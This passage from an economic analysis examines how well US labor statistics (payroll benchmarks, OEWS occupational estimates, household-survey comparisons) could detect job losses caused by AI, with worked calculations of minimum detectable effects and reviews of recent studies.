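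*BLS Establishment Survey National Estimates Revised to Incorporate March 2024 Benchmarks* (2025) and BLS's *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026) give the final revisions for 2024 and 2025. BLS's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026) gives the first estimate for 2026. The last column of the table shows each revision divided by the standard error of a 12-month change, which is about 171,000.

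| Year to March | Preliminary revision | Final revision | Latest figure, per month | Size in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | −818,000 | −598,000 | −50,000 | 3.5 |
| 2025 | −911,000 | −861,000 | −72,000 | 5.0 |
| 2026 | −79,000 | Due February 2027 | −7,000 | 0.5 |

Sampling error alone would almost never produce a revision of 3.5 or 5 standard errors. Most of the error in those two years must have had other causes, such as employers not replying or mistakes in the allowance for new firms.

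Each overstatement could have hidden a shock of about the same size. In the year to March 2025, AI could have eliminated 72,000 jobs a month, and the published figures would still have shown at least as much growth as there would have been without those losses. The equivalent figure is 50,000 a month for the year to March 2024, but only about 7,000 for the latest year.

A large downward revision by BLS can look like evidence of an AI shock. The March 2024 benchmark lowered the job count by 380,000 in professional and business services and by 63,000 in information, two sectors that employ many programmers and office workers. Together these cuts equaled about three-quarters of the total revision. But BLS had also revised professional and business services down every year from 2014 to 2020, before ChatGPT existed, including by 270,000 in 2017. The sector's 2024 cut was larger than any of those,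 so AI could have contributed, but the survey's tendency to overstate employment in this sector is at least as plausible an explanation.

In the latest year, the survey may have made the opposite error, overstating job losses in the information sector. It showed the sector losing 120,000 jobs in the 12 months to September 2026, three times the margin of error. The preliminary benchmark raised the sector's March 2026 level by 87,000, or 3 percent. That implies a count of about 2.9 million, compared with 2,856,000 a year earlier, so the sector may not have shrunk in the year to March. BLS normally introduces changes to employers' industry codes in the first quarter, and these may account for some of the difference. If BLS spreads the correction evenly over the year to March, as it usually does, the loss in the 12 months to September would shrink by more than a third, to about 76,000, which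 would still be statistically significant.

The total for 2026 is small because large errors offset one another. The survey overstated retail employment by 155,000 and understated transportation and warehousing employment by 135,000. The total could also change sign in the final revision, which was higher than the preliminary one in each of the five years from 2021 to 2025, by an average of 118,000.

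Past benchmark revisions offer a way to include all these errors in the minimum detectable loss. The root mean square of the ten final revisions from 2016 to 2025 (the square root of the average squared revision) is about 409,000 jobs, 2.4 times the sampling error over 12 months. Using it as the standard error gives

minimum detectable loss over a year = 2.485 × 409,000 ≈ 1.0 million jobs.

This figure is rough because it rests on only ten revisions, two of which dominate the result. But it suggests that before the tax records arrive, the smallest loss the survey could reliably detect over a year is about 85,000 jobs a month, compared with the 35,000 implied by sampling error alone. If AI displaced 100,000 workers a month, about 680,000 of them would be without a job after 12 months, and the survey would have only about an even chance of detecting the shock.

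### How long the correction takes

A shock that began in April 2026 would first affect the benchmark for March 2027. BLS would probably publish the preliminary revision in late summer 2027 and the final one in February 2028, almost two years after the shock began.

The QCEW itself comes out sooner. In *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*, Berger (2026) listed December 2, 2026 as the release date for the April to June figures, five months after the quarter ended, and noted that these figures could change the expected benchmark revision. Private payroll records from companies such as ADP are available even sooner but cover only those companies' clients.

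The benchmark also shows little about when a loss occurred. BLS assumes that the survey's error built up at a steady rate, so it spreads the correction evenly over the 12 months to March. If employers suddenly cut 300,000 jobs in November 2025 and the survey missed it, the revised series would show 25,000 fewer jobs added in every month from April 2025 to March 2026, including the seven months before the cut. An analyst who compared this series with the release date of an AI model would find no break. The QCEW's monthly counts would show the timing better.

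### Firms that open and close

A new firm cannot enter the sample until at least a year after it hires its first employee. A closed firm usually does not reply, and BLS often cannot tell it from an open firm that did not reply. BLS deals with both problems in two steps.

BLS first leaves firms that stop replying out of the growth calculation, which in effect assumes that their jobs grew at the same rate as jobs at the firms that replied. Suppose an industry has 1,000 jobs, firms with 20 of those jobs close, and employment at the rest does not change. BLS's estimate stays at 1,000. Openings and closings usually rise and fall together, and the estimate is correct if new firms have hired 20 people. If no new firms have opened, it is 20 jobs too high.

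New firms usually create more jobs than this step allows for, so BLS adds a forecast of the remainder. It bases the forecast on about five years of tax records, ending with the same quarter of the previous year. From November 2025 to October 2026, the forecasts added 940,000 jobs before seasonal adjustment, while the published payroll total rose by 922,000. A 10 percent error in the forecasts would therefore change the year's published job growth by about 10 percent. These figures don't show that existing firms shrank, because the forecast covers only what the first step leaves out, and Decker warns that such comparisons can mislead.

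Such errors are most likely at a turning point, when the relationship between business openings and closings departs from its recent pattern. In the year to March 2009, during the Great Recession, the survey overstated employment by 902,000. Decker reports that the forecasts were far off in that recession, and that BLS responded by updating them quarterly instead of yearly from 2011.

AI could cause a similar error without a recession. If it put small translation or design agencies out of business and no comparable firms replaced them, BLS would keep counting jobs at new firms that did not exist. If it let founders start companies with fewer employees, forecasts based on the previous five years would overestimate hiring.

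Since January 2026, BLS has adjusted each forecast for the growth that surviving firms report in the current month. According to Decker, applying this method to part of 2024 reduced the March 2025 revision by about 200,000 jobs. The method should respond faster to a downturn that affects existing firms too, but it may also amplify random changes in the sample. It would help less if AI discouraged new firms while existing ones kept growing.

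### Losses confined to some occupations

The CES records the industry of a job but not the occupation. BLS's *Technical Notes for the Current Employment Statistics Survey* explains that all the jobs at a worksite count toward the industry of its main activity. A programmer's job at a hospital counts as a health care job, and a customer-service agent's job at a bank counts as a financial job.

Suppose an occupation has 1 million workers, spread evenly across the ten private sectors that BLS reports, and loses a fifth of its jobs in a year. Each sector would lose 20,000 jobs, too few for the survey to detect reliably in any sector. The total loss of 200,000 would be less than half of the smallest national loss the survey could detect, which is 424,000. If the same employers hired 200,000 people for other work, the payroll count would not fall.

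Losses concentrated in one sector are easier to detect, but the benchmark revisions for a sector can be as large as the loss itself.

| Sector | Jobs in March 2025 | Smallest detectable loss over 12 months, from sampling error alone | March 2024 revision | March 2026 preliminary revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 2.9 million | 60,000 | −63,000 | +87,000 |
| Financial activities | 9.1 million | 69,000 | −76,000 | +85,000 |
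| Professional and business services | 22.2 million | 148,000 | −380,000 | −76,000 |

BLS also publishes employment for nearly 900 more detailed industries, a few of which employ mostly one kind of worker. A collapse in demand for call-center agents would probably show up among firms that run call centers for other companies, but it would be much harder to see among agents whom banks, insurers and retailers employ directly. If a bank outsourced its call center, financial-sector employment would fall even though AI had displaced nobody.

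## Occupational employment statistics

Unlike the payroll survey, the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS) survey shows which occupations lose jobs. BLS designed it to give precise estimates for a single point in time, even for small areas, by combining three years of responses. A sudden loss of jobs therefore appears in the estimates gradually.

### How BLS combines three years of answers

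Every May and November, BLS contacts a new group of 186,000 to 189,000 establishments, called a panel. According to BLS, the May 2025 estimates combine six panels, the oldest from November 2022. An establishment selected for one panel cannot be selected for the next five unless it is a government body, so BLS surveys even the largest private employers only once every three years.

BLS used to give the six panels roughly equal weight, which produced an average of three years of staffing, and then scaled that average to current total employment. It switched to a method called MB3 with the May 2021 estimates and recalculated the estimates for 2015 to 2020 with the same method, as BLS's *New estimation methodology* explains.

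*Model-based estimates for the Occupational Employment Statistics program* (Dey, Piccone and Miller 2019) describes how MB3 works. If an establishment answered in the past three years, BLS keeps the mix of occupations it reported, as long as its industry, location and ownership are unchanged and its headcount is still similar. For every other establishment in the country, BLS predicts the mix from five to ten similar establishments that answered, known as donors. It gives more weight to donors that are close in size, area and industry, and to those that answered recently. The factor for recency falls from 1 for the newest panel to 1/6 for the oldest.

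Dey and colleagues illustrate this with an establishment of 100 workers whose staffing is predicted from five donor establishments. One occupation's share of staff ranged from 0 to 38 percent across the donors, and the method predicted that 22 of the 100 workers were in that occupation. In their test on May 2016 data, BLS had to predict the staffing of 7 million establishments with 95 million jobs, about 70 percent of the employment covered.

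Because MB3 gives more weight to recent responses, the newest panel accounted for 29 percent of estimated employment in that test. The five older panels accounted for 23, 19, 13, 10 and 7 percent.

### A sudden loss of 20 percent

Suppose an occupation lost a fifth of its jobs between the May and November 2026 panels, but employers hired enough workers in other occupations to keep their total headcount unchanged. The table shows how much of the loss would appear in each May's estimates, assuming the 2016 panel shares still apply and BLS publishes the estimates the following spring.

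| Estimates for | Likely publication | Panels collected after the loss | Loss shown under simple pooling | Loss shown under MB3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Spring 2027 | 0 of 6 | 0% | 0% |
| May 2027 | Spring 2028 | 2 of 6 | 6.7% | 10.4% |
| May 2028 | Spring 2029 | 4 of 6 | 13.3% | 16.8% |
| May 2029 | Spring 2030 | 6 of 6 | 20% | 20% |

The next estimates would show none of the loss, because BLS collected all their data before it happened. The estimates after that would show a third of the loss under simple pooling and about half under MB3. The full 20 percent would appear more than three years after the loss, and it would look like a gradual decline that no one could match to the release of a particular AI model. If the loss had come six months later, between the November and May panels, the May 2027 estimates would show a decline of only 3.3 percent under simple pooling or 5.8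 percent under MB3.

MB3 probably helps less with large employers. Suppose a bank answered the survey in May 2026 and replaced a fifth of its customer service staff with engineers in June. Its headcount would still be well within the 50 percent tolerance, so BLS would keep using the old staffing pattern until the May 2029 estimates.

Layoffs that shrink an establishment without changing its mix of occupations appear in the estimates sooner. BLS sets each establishment's total employment from recent tax records, so if a call center cut every kind of job by a fifth, the next estimates to use those records would reflect the cut. The long delay applies to changes in the mix of occupations within an establishment, where the early effects of AI might well occur.

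BLS has long warned against reading OEWS as a time series. Its *Frequently Asked Questions*, in a version archived in 2017, said that pooling limited the data's usefulness for that purpose. Dey and colleagues note that even with MB3, annual comparisons would require a new sample design, which BLS researchers had recommended but the agency had not adopted. BLS still used the six-panel design for May 2025. *OEWS Wages*, from California's Employment Development Department (EDD), also discourages comparisons between periods, partly because methods and occupational codes change.

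### The 18 occupations BLS linked to AI

Journalists and analysts compare the years anyway, since no other official source has the same occupational detail. In 2024 BLS named 18 occupations where it thought it reasonable to expect an effect from AI, but cautioned that the list was neither exhaustive nor definitive. The full list, in Gizmodo's *American Jobs with AI Exposure Really Are Starting to Disappear, Data Show*, includes customer service representatives, translators, graphic designers, paralegals and four kinds of secretary, but not programmers.

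A Bloomberg analysis in the Daily Herald, *US is starting to see heavy job losses*, found that employment in these 18 occupations, about 10 million jobs, fell by 0.2 percent from May 2024 to May 2025. Total employment grew by 0.8 percent. Medical secretaries grew quickly in number as health care expanded, and employment in the other 17 occupations fell by 1.6 percent, the same as the year before.

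Leaving out medical secretaries makes the group's employment look much worse, but it means choosing the group after seeing the result. BLS had expected AI to affect this occupation too, and AI may have slowed its growth. To be even-handed, an analyst who removed it would also have to remove occupations that were shrinking for reasons unrelated to AI. It would be better to compare each occupation's growth with that of the industries that employ it.

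Employment across the 17 occupations fell 1.6 percent, or about 150,000 jobs. Customer service representatives accounted for most of that loss, with a drop of 130,180 jobs, or 4.8 percent. Total employment in the other 16 barely changed, although general secretaries lost 31,030 jobs and one group of sales representatives lost 28,670.

Sampling error cannot explain the fall in customer service employment. BLS put the standard error of the employment estimate at 0.5 percent in May 2023. If the standard error was similar in the next two years and the errors were independent, the standard error of the change was about 0.7 percent, and the fall was almost seven times as large.

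The whole group has no published standard error. If it were also 0.5 percent, the group's 1.6 percent fall excluding medical secretaries would be statistically significant, but its 0.2 percent fall and the one-point gap with total employment would not. The error is probably smaller, because errors in the 18 occupations partly cancel and the two releases share four of their six panels. At 0.25 percent, the gap would be significant but the 0.2 percent fall still would not. The data therefore indicate that customer service employment fell, and probably that the group grew more slowly than total employment, but not that the group shrank.

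The data show much less clearly when these changes happened. The panels that dropped out between the two releases dated from November 2021 and May 2022, according to BLS's *Technical Notes for May 2024 OEWS Estimates*. If an occupation's share of staff had declined steadily since late 2021, the 2016 panel shares imply that only about 40 percent of the fall reported for the year to May 2025 would have occurred in that year. About 11 percent would have occurred before ChatGPT's release. Because the panels overlap, some of the same underlying change also contributes to the declines reported in consecutive years, so a second year of decline is only partly new evidence.

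The May 2022 and May 2025 estimates share no panels, so comparing them avoids the overlap. Over those three years, employment fell by 26.2 percent among credit authorizers, checkers and clerks, by 20.8 percent among broadcast announcers and disc jockeys, and by 13.2 percent among sales engineers. But the panels behind the May 2022 estimates go back to November 2019, so the baseline mixes staffing from before the pandemic with staffing during the disruption that followed. These were also the three steepest of 18 declines, and selecting the steepest favors occupations in which sampling error exaggerated the loss.

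### The 2026 exposure categories

In August 2026 BLS published a broader classification, which rates the AI exposure of 831 occupations as low, moderate, high or very high. Analysts can test this fixed list against later employment data, so they do not have to choose the exposed occupations themselves.

BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* describes how BLS grouped occupations by AI exposure. BLS started with five existing sets of scores. Three are theoretical, including the scores from *GPTs are GPTs*, and two use records of how people use Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. BLS converted each score to a percentile rank, took separate medians of the theoretical and usage ranks, and used a clustering algorithm to group occupations by the two medians. It estimated 211 of the 4,155 ranks because some sources did not cover every occupation.

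The five sources are not fully independent. One of the other theoretical scores uses the *GPTs are GPTs* framework with a different model as the rater, and Anthropic's measure counts a task only if *GPTs are GPTs* rated it as feasible. A mistake in that framework could therefore affect three of the five sources.

The theoretical scores reflect AI capabilities as of mid-2023 or earlier, and most of the sources leave out image and video generation. The categories are also relative, so the percentile ranks would not change if AI became able to do twice as much of the work in every occupation.

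BLS does not treat AI exposure as a forecast of job losses. TechInformed reports that 206 occupations are in the "very high" exposure category. They include customer service representatives, whose employment BLS projects to fall by 5 percent by 2035, and web developers, whose employment it projects to grow by nearly 4 percent. Averaging employment changes across the category could hide losses in some occupations that are offset by gains in others.

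BLS's employment projections are not a good baseline for measuring AI's effect either, because they already include some of it. According to BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, the agency assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace and adjusts further only when it has convincing evidence. It projects that the number of customer service representatives will fall by 141,800 over the decade to 2035, barely more than the OEWS showed for the year to May 2025.

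### Occupations in the household survey

The CPS also records occupation, and it does so every month. For most occupations, though, the sample is too small to show anything but a very large loss. If the 70 or so respondents in an occupation of 250,000 workers were a simple random sample, the standard error of the occupation's size would be about 1/√70, or 12 percent. For a comparison of two independent months,

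minimum detectable loss = 2.8 × √2 × 12 percent ≈ 47 percent.

Some households are in both samples, which would lower the minimum detectable loss somewhat. Averaging 12 months lowers it further, but the same households answer repeatedly, so under the survey's rotation 12 monthly samples contain only about 3.4 times as many different households as one. Averaging brings the minimum detectable loss down to about 26 percent, which is still too high to reliably detect the 20 percent loss in the earlier example.

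By the same calculation, however, the CPS could detect a 20 percent loss between two months in any occupation with more than about 1.4 million workers. If the roughly 2.6 million customer service representatives suddenly lost a fifth of their jobs, the CPS would probably show it within a couple of months, while the OEWS would take more than a year.

Researchers usually combine occupations into exposure groups, but the groups become small again when workers are also divided by age. *Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, a Dallas Fed analysis by Atkinson and Yamco, therefore uses 12-month moving averages. These reduce the noise but take longer to show changes. Six months after a sudden loss, a 12-month average would show only half of it.

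Coding errors also weaken the comparison. Coders assign each job to an occupation from a short description, often given by another member of the household, and two descriptions of the same job can receive different codes. If a tenth of the workers recorded in an exposed occupation really belong to occupations that AI has not affected, a true loss of 20 percent would appear as 18 percent. The errors matter more when a researcher follows individuals from month to month, because a change of code looks like a change of job.

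The CPS classifies unemployed people by the occupation of their last job, whatever work they are looking for. Atkinson and Yamco give the example of a computer science graduate who never finds work as a programmer and last worked in a café. The survey would count this graduate as an unemployed food service worker, so AI's effect on programming would appear as higher unemployment in an occupation with little exposure to AI. Atkinson and Yamco therefore did not use the occupations of unemployed people to measure exposure.

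### An index of change in the occupational mix

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, avoids the need to track any one occupation by measuring how much the whole mix of jobs has changed. Its researchers built a dissimilarity index from CPS data and followed it month by month from ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Such an index normally takes the form

index = ½ × the sum over all occupations of |share of workers now − share at the start|.

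If clerical work fell from 12 to 9 percent of employment, health care rose from 10 to 13 percent and nothing else changed, the index would be ½ × (3 + 3) = 3 percentage points. That is the share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore the original mix.

The first results, in October 2025, covered 33 months. Datamation reports that the researchers found the occupational mix was changing somewhat faster than in the past, but that the acceleration began before AI was widely used at work. They also found no clear relationship between AI exposure and employment. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, the researchers described a broadly stable labor market. A 2026 update still found only modest effects, similar to those of computers and the internet in their early years, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale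 analysis finds*.

These comparisons can rule out very rapid movement of workers between occupations, but displacing a large number of workers would barely change the index. About 164 million people were employed in November 2026. If AI eliminated an occupation of 250,000 people and all of them found other work, the index would rise by at most 0.15 points. If the 18 occupations on BLS's list lost a fifth of their 10 million jobs, the index would rise by about 1.2 points.

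Sampling error can produce larger values than these. Because the index adds up absolute differences, errors in different occupations cannot cancel, and the index would be above zero even if the occupational mix had not changed. With 500 occupations of equal size and about 47,000 employed respondents each month, comparing two independent months would give an index of nearly 6 points by chance. Using broader occupational groups or averaging over longer periods reduces this error. Earlier periods contain similar noise, but CPS response rates have fallen sharply since 2013, so sampling error probably adds more to the index now than it did in the computer and internet eras.

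Some kinds of displacement would not affect the index. If every occupation lost 5 percent of its jobs, the shares would stay the same. They would also stay the same if employers replaced junior programmers with an equal number of senior ones, or cut translators' hours and pay without dismissing them. The newsletter writer Friedman made a similar objection to the Yale study, arguing that AI had changed work in ways such tools could not detect. Displacement could even lower the index. If AI reduced the number of medical secretaries, whose share of employment has been growing, the mix of jobs would move back toward that of November 2022.

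## Household-survey comparisons of AI-exposed and less exposed workers

Most researchers who look for an AI labor shock in the CPS test whether workers with high AI exposure have fared worse than others since ChatGPT's release, whereas the Yale index measures the whole mix of jobs. Economists call this comparison between groups a difference-in-differences. If unemployment rises from 3.0 to 3.8 percent among exposed workers and from 6.0 to 6.6 percent among the others, the estimate is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 percentage points. A recession that added the same amount to both rates would not change the estimate.

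### What the comparison removes and what it costs

Comparing AI-exposed workers with less exposed ones removes only the shocks that affect both groups equally. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee 2026) groups occupations by how much their AI exposure has grown since before ChatGPT. In the spring of 2020, unemployment rose by about 16 percentage points in the quarter with the least growth in exposure, which includes much in-person work, and by about 5 points in the quarter with the most. A difference-in-differences estimate for those months would have shown unemployment rising about 11 points less among the most exposed workers, for reasons unrelated to AI.

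The comparison also removes any effect AI has on both groups. If displaced office workers take restaurant jobs that other people would have had, unemployment rises among the less exposed too, and the gap between the groups understates the shock.

Comparing groups of workers also means using smaller samples, which makes changes harder to detect. The standard error of a monthly change in the unemployment-rate gap between the most exposed quarter of workers and the least exposed 30 percent would be about 0.35 percentage points if both groups had the national unemployment rate. With a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the smallest detectable change in the gap would be about 1 percentage point, compared with 0.36 points for the national rate.

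However, the comparison can detect a smaller rise in the number of unemployed people than the national unemployment rate can. If all the extra unemployed people came from the exposed quarter of workers, one month's change in the gap would probably reveal an increase of about 415,000, compared with about 615,000 for the national rate. Researchers can also detect smaller lasting shocks by averaging many months.

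### The Anthropic study

*Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory 2026), the Anthropic study that introduced observed exposure, compared the quarter of workers with the highest exposure scores with the 30 percent who scored zero. Programmers, customer service representatives and data entry keyers rank near the top, while cooks, bartenders and lifeguards score zero. Even before ChatGPT's release, the exposed workers earned 47 percent more on average, and 17.4 percent of them had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5 percent of the unexposed.

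Since ChatGPT's release, unemployment has risen slightly more in the exposed group, but the difference is indistinguishable from zero. Massenkoff and McCrory varied the cutoff for "exposed" from the median worker to the 95th percentile, and at every cutoff unemployment among the exposed was flat or lower relative to the others. They also found no clear effect when they looked only at workers aged 22 to 25, or when they used unemployment-insurance claims instead of survey answers.

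They gave a ballpark estimate that their method could detect a relative rise in unemployment of about 1 percentage point. For a quarter of the labor force, or about 43 million people, that is about 430,000 more unemployed people, enough to raise the national unemployment rate by a quarter of a point.

Massenkoff and McCrory gave two examples of shocks that would exceed this threshold. In the first, every worker in the most exposed tenth loses their job, which would raise unemployment from 3 to 43 percent in the exposed quarter and from 4 to 13 percent nationally. A rise that large would be obvious without a difference-in-differences analysis. The second, milder example is a "Great Recession for white-collar workers." Unemployment doubled from 5 to 10 percent in the recession of 2007 to 2009, and a similar doubling among exposed workers would raise their rate from 3 to 6 percent, adding about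 1.3 million unemployed people. Massenkoff and McCrory expect their method would detect this increase.

The 1-point threshold may be too high for a shock that lasted the whole period. Meng and Chen's re-estimate of the same gap has a standard error of about 0.19 points, which implies a minimum detectable effect of about 0.5 points, or 220,000 people.

### Recent shocks in a long average

The headline result is an average over all the months since ChatGPT's release, so a recent shock has little effect on it. From November 2022 to January 2026 is 39 months. If unemployment among exposed workers rose by 1 point in only the last six of them, then

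change in the average = 1 point × 6/39 ≈ 0.15 points.

That is well below either threshold. A shock that began six months before the data ended would have to raise unemployment among exposed workers by 6.5 percentage points, or 2.8 million people, to move the average by a full point. Even a half-point move would require an increase of more than 3 points.

The white-collar recession that Massenkoff and McCrory describe could therefore go undetected for some time. If unemployment among exposed workers doubled overnight from 3 to 6 percent, the 39-month average would rise by 1 point only if the doubling happened at least 13 months before the data ended. If the rate instead took 18 months to climb to 6 percent, the climb would need to start about 22 months before the data ended.

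Adding later months to the average makes this worse. By November 2026, the period since ChatGPT's release was 49 months long, and the latest six months made up only 12 percent of it.

This matters because workplace use of AI changed so much within the period. Dominski and colleagues date the widespread use of AI agents at work to January 2026, so we can learn almost nothing about agents from an average that ends in that month.

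An analyst can avoid the dilution by estimating the gap for the latest six months alone. The standard error would be at most about 2.5 times as large, so the minimum detectable effect would be no more than about 1.3 points. The six-month estimate is a much better test for a recent shock, while the long average is better for a small one that has lasted for years. Massenkoff and McCrory also plotted the gap over time, which could show a sudden break that isn't visible in the average.

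### Different exposure scores, different answers

Other CPS studies divide workers differently, and some find that unemployment has risen more among exposed workers. But *AI and Jobs* (Eckhardt and Goldschlag, 2025), a study for the Economic Innovation Group, found a smaller rise among them. It sorted workers into fifths by an exposure score based on the abilities each occupation requires. Between 2022 and early 2025, the unemployment rate rose by 0.30 percentage points in the most exposed fifth and 0.94 points in the least exposed fifth. Exposed workers were no more likely than before to leave the labor force or move to less exposed occupations.

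Eckhardt and Goldschlag then repeated the analysis with four other scores, comparing the most exposed fifth with everyone else. With two of the scores, the unemployment rate rose 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points more for the exposed group between 2022–2023 and 2024–2025. The larger difference amounts to only about 100,000 people. Language models assigned both scores, and one was GPT-4's version of the *GPTs are GPTs* score.

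In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (2026), Federal Reserve Board economists Ahn and Carollo used the same GPT-4 score and found a larger difference. Their top group contains only occupations in which AI could speed up at least 75 percent of tasks. These about 20 occupations, which include software developers and bookkeeping clerks, employ 4 percent of the labor force. From late 2022 to May 2026, the unemployment rate rose by 1.4 percentage points in this group, 0.6 points in the next most exposed group, and 0.4 points in the two least exposed groups.

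The extra 1 point in the top group is only about 70,000 people, or 0.04 points on the national unemployment rate. It is also close to the smallest difference the survey can detect. Each respondent represents 3,500 people, so the group has about 2,000 respondents a month. With a sample that size, a change between two 12-month averages must be at least about 0.9 points to be detectable, even if the occupations themselves add no further noise.

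A broader exposed group could easily hide such a rise. If these workers all belonged to the most exposed quarter of workers and nobody else in that group was affected, the group's unemployment rate would rise by only 0.16 percentage points. But this dilution cannot fully explain Anthropic's null result, because Massenkoff and McCrory found no increase even among the most exposed 5 percent of workers. Their score ranks occupations differently because it is based on actual use of Claude, and their data end earlier.

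Most comparisons leave out people without a previous job because the CPS records no occupation for them, and this also affects the result. Ahn and Carollo found that about 0.2 percentage points of the 0.7-point rise in the national unemployment rate from November 2022 to May 2026 came from unemployed people whom they could not match to an exposure score. Nearly all of these people were new entrants to the labor force.

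When Ahn and Carollo assigned these entrants the exposure scores of workers with similar characteristics and little work history, many fell into the least exposed group. This raised the measured increase in that group's unemployment from 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points and halved its gap with the most exposed group. If some of these entrants were looking for office jobs that employers no longer offered, this method would count AI's effect on them as unemployment in low-exposure work.

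### Slower hiring or more layoffs

Ahn and Carollo attribute most of the extra unemployment to slower hiring. The share of unemployed people who found a job each month fell most in the top exposure group, while job losses rose only slightly more there than elsewhere. Kaymak (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, an analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland. Unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among young workers, because workers in those occupations take longer to find new jobs, not because they lose jobs faster.

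In a worker-level analysis, Ahn and Carollo also estimated that since 2023, an unemployed worker whose exposure score was one standard deviation higher has been 1.08 percentage points less likely to find a job in a given month. The standard error is 0.32 points, so the minimum detectable effect is about 0.9 points.

However, this estimate compares workers within the same period, so it does not measure a change. Exposed workers were already slower to find jobs before ChatGPT. Over 2012 to 2026 as a whole, 22.9 percent of unemployed workers with high exposure in industries with high AI adoption found a job each month, compared with 28.5 percent of those with low exposure in industries with low adoption. The larger fall in job finding among exposed workers since late 2022 is better evidence of a change.

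Hiring has slowed for less exposed workers too. Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Aggregate or Structural?*, found that the job-finding rate fell most among workers in highly exposed occupations who usually have steady employment. But less exposed workers accounted for about half of the national decline since mid-2023. From November 2022 to September 2025, according to the Richmond Fed, the rate fell by 13 points among all workers who usually have steady employment and by 2 points among those with weaker ties to work. Workers' job histories may therefore explain part of what looks like an effect of exposure.

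Massenkoff and McCrory looked for slower hiring among people aged 22 to 25 by comparing each person's survey answers in consecutive months. The share who started a job in an unexposed occupation stayed at about 2 percent a month, while the share who started one in a highly exposed occupation fell by about half a percentage point in 2024. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, the share starting jobs in highly exposed occupations was 14 percent lower than in 2022, which was barely statistically significant. They found no such drop among older workers.

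A drop of 14 percent that is barely significant implies a standard error of about 7 percent and a minimum detectable effect of about 20 percent. If hiring really fell by 14 percent, the test had only about an even chance of detecting it. The drop may also have harmless causes, since some of these young people may have stayed in their existing jobs, taken jobs elsewhere or returned to school. Mistakes in recording job changes add uncertainty.

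### Young workers' employment

Dominski and colleagues tested directly for a drop in employment, using CPS data on 451 occupations. They had three language models rate how much of each occupation's work AI could do at four stages, from the years before chatbots to the agents of 2026. They then tested whether employment and unemployment changed more from the first half of 2023 to the first half of 2026 in occupations whose exposure had grown more. They compared occupations whose workers were similar in age, sex, race, education and region.

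The table gives the estimates for occupations whose exposure grew by one standard deviation more, about the gap between the average office-support occupation and the average computer occupation. Employment is in log points, each roughly 1 percent. The last two columns apply the multiple of 2.8, and the final column also scales the result to the difference between the most and least exposed quarters of occupations, which is about 2.6 standard deviations.

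| Outcome | Estimate | Standard error | Minimum detectable effect | The same, top against bottom quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, all workers | +0.16 points | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.9 |
| Unemployment, under 30 | −0.04 points | 0.30 | 0.84 | 2.2 |
| Unemployment, college graduates of all ages | +0.55 points | 0.20 | 0.56 | 1.5 |
| Employment, all workers | −1.89 log points | 1.45 | 4.1 | 11 |
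| Employment, under 30 | −8.20 log points | 1.92 | 5.4 | 14 |
| Employment, under 30 without a degree | −9.80 log points | 2.58 | 7.2 | 19 |
| Employment, under 30 with a degree | −2.87 log points | 3.46 | 9.7 | 25 |

The number of workers under 30 fell by about 8 percent more in occupations with the larger increase in exposure, a difference more than four times its standard error. Payroll-processor records show a similar decline among young workers. Total employment did not clearly change, but this is compatible with the decline among young workers. Workers under 30 make up about a quarter of employment, so an 8 percent loss among them would lower the total by about 2 percent. The estimate for all workers is almost exactly that, but the test could reliably detect only changes at least twice as large.

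Unemployment among young workers did not rise with exposure. Because the CPS classifies unemployed people by their last job, this suggests that employers hired fewer young workers rather than laying more off. Dominski and colleagues also followed individuals from month to month and found that fewer young people without jobs entered exposed occupations, a difference of 0.50 fewer per 100 young workers a month (standard error 0.27). This result alone would be weak evidence.

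The unemployment estimate for young workers does not contradict Kaymak's finding that their unemployment rose. The test's minimum detectable effect is 0.84 points per standard deviation, so it could easily have missed a rise of half a point.

The evidence is even less certain for college graduates under 30, whose employment would have to fall by almost 10 percent per standard deviation of AI exposure for the test to detect the decline reliably. The decline appears larger among young people without a degree, but the difference between the two estimates is only about 1.6 times its standard error, and Dominski and colleagues say they cannot distinguish them.

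Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined a group at particular risk from slower hiring. They measured unemployment in June, July and August 2026 among people aged 22 to 25 whose highest degree was a bachelor's and who were no longer in school. These months matter because unemployment among recent graduates is nearly 2 percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year.

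Fairlie and Wu compared recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026 with the previous four summers, and with unemployment among older graduates and young people without a degree. They found no significant rise in any comparison. They also counted "sidelined" graduates, who say they want a job but are not actively searching. Including them raised the unemployment rate by nearly 2 percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

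The CPS interviews few people in a group this specific. Suppose that 4 million people fit the description and that 8 percent of them are usually unemployed in summer. The CPS would reach about 1,700 different people in the group over three months, because most households are interviewed in more than one of those months. The minimum detectable rise over the average of four earlier summers would be about 2 percentage points, from 8 to 10 percent. Comparing the change with another group's would add error. The study is therefore good evidence against a sudden jump in graduate unemployment, but a rise of 1 point could have gone unnoticed.

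### The choice of base period

A difference-in-differences analysis measures change from a starting point, and the pandemic left few normal ones. Dominski and colleagues avoided starting in 2020 or 2021, when young workers in less exposed jobs had lost far more employment than those in exposed jobs. Because the less exposed jobs later recovered, any three-year comparison starting in those years would show exposed occupations falling behind, even if AI had no effect.

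A 2022 baseline also has problems, because employers were hiring unusually fast that year and the two groups were still recovering from the pandemic at different speeds. If unemployment in the least exposed jobs was abnormally low in 2022, some of the 0.94-point rise that Eckhardt and Goldschlag found in those jobs was a return to normal, which could have hidden an AI effect in the exposed group. But if exposed occupations were hiring unusually many young people in 2022, Massenkoff and McCrory's 14 percent drop overstates how far hiring fell below its normal level.

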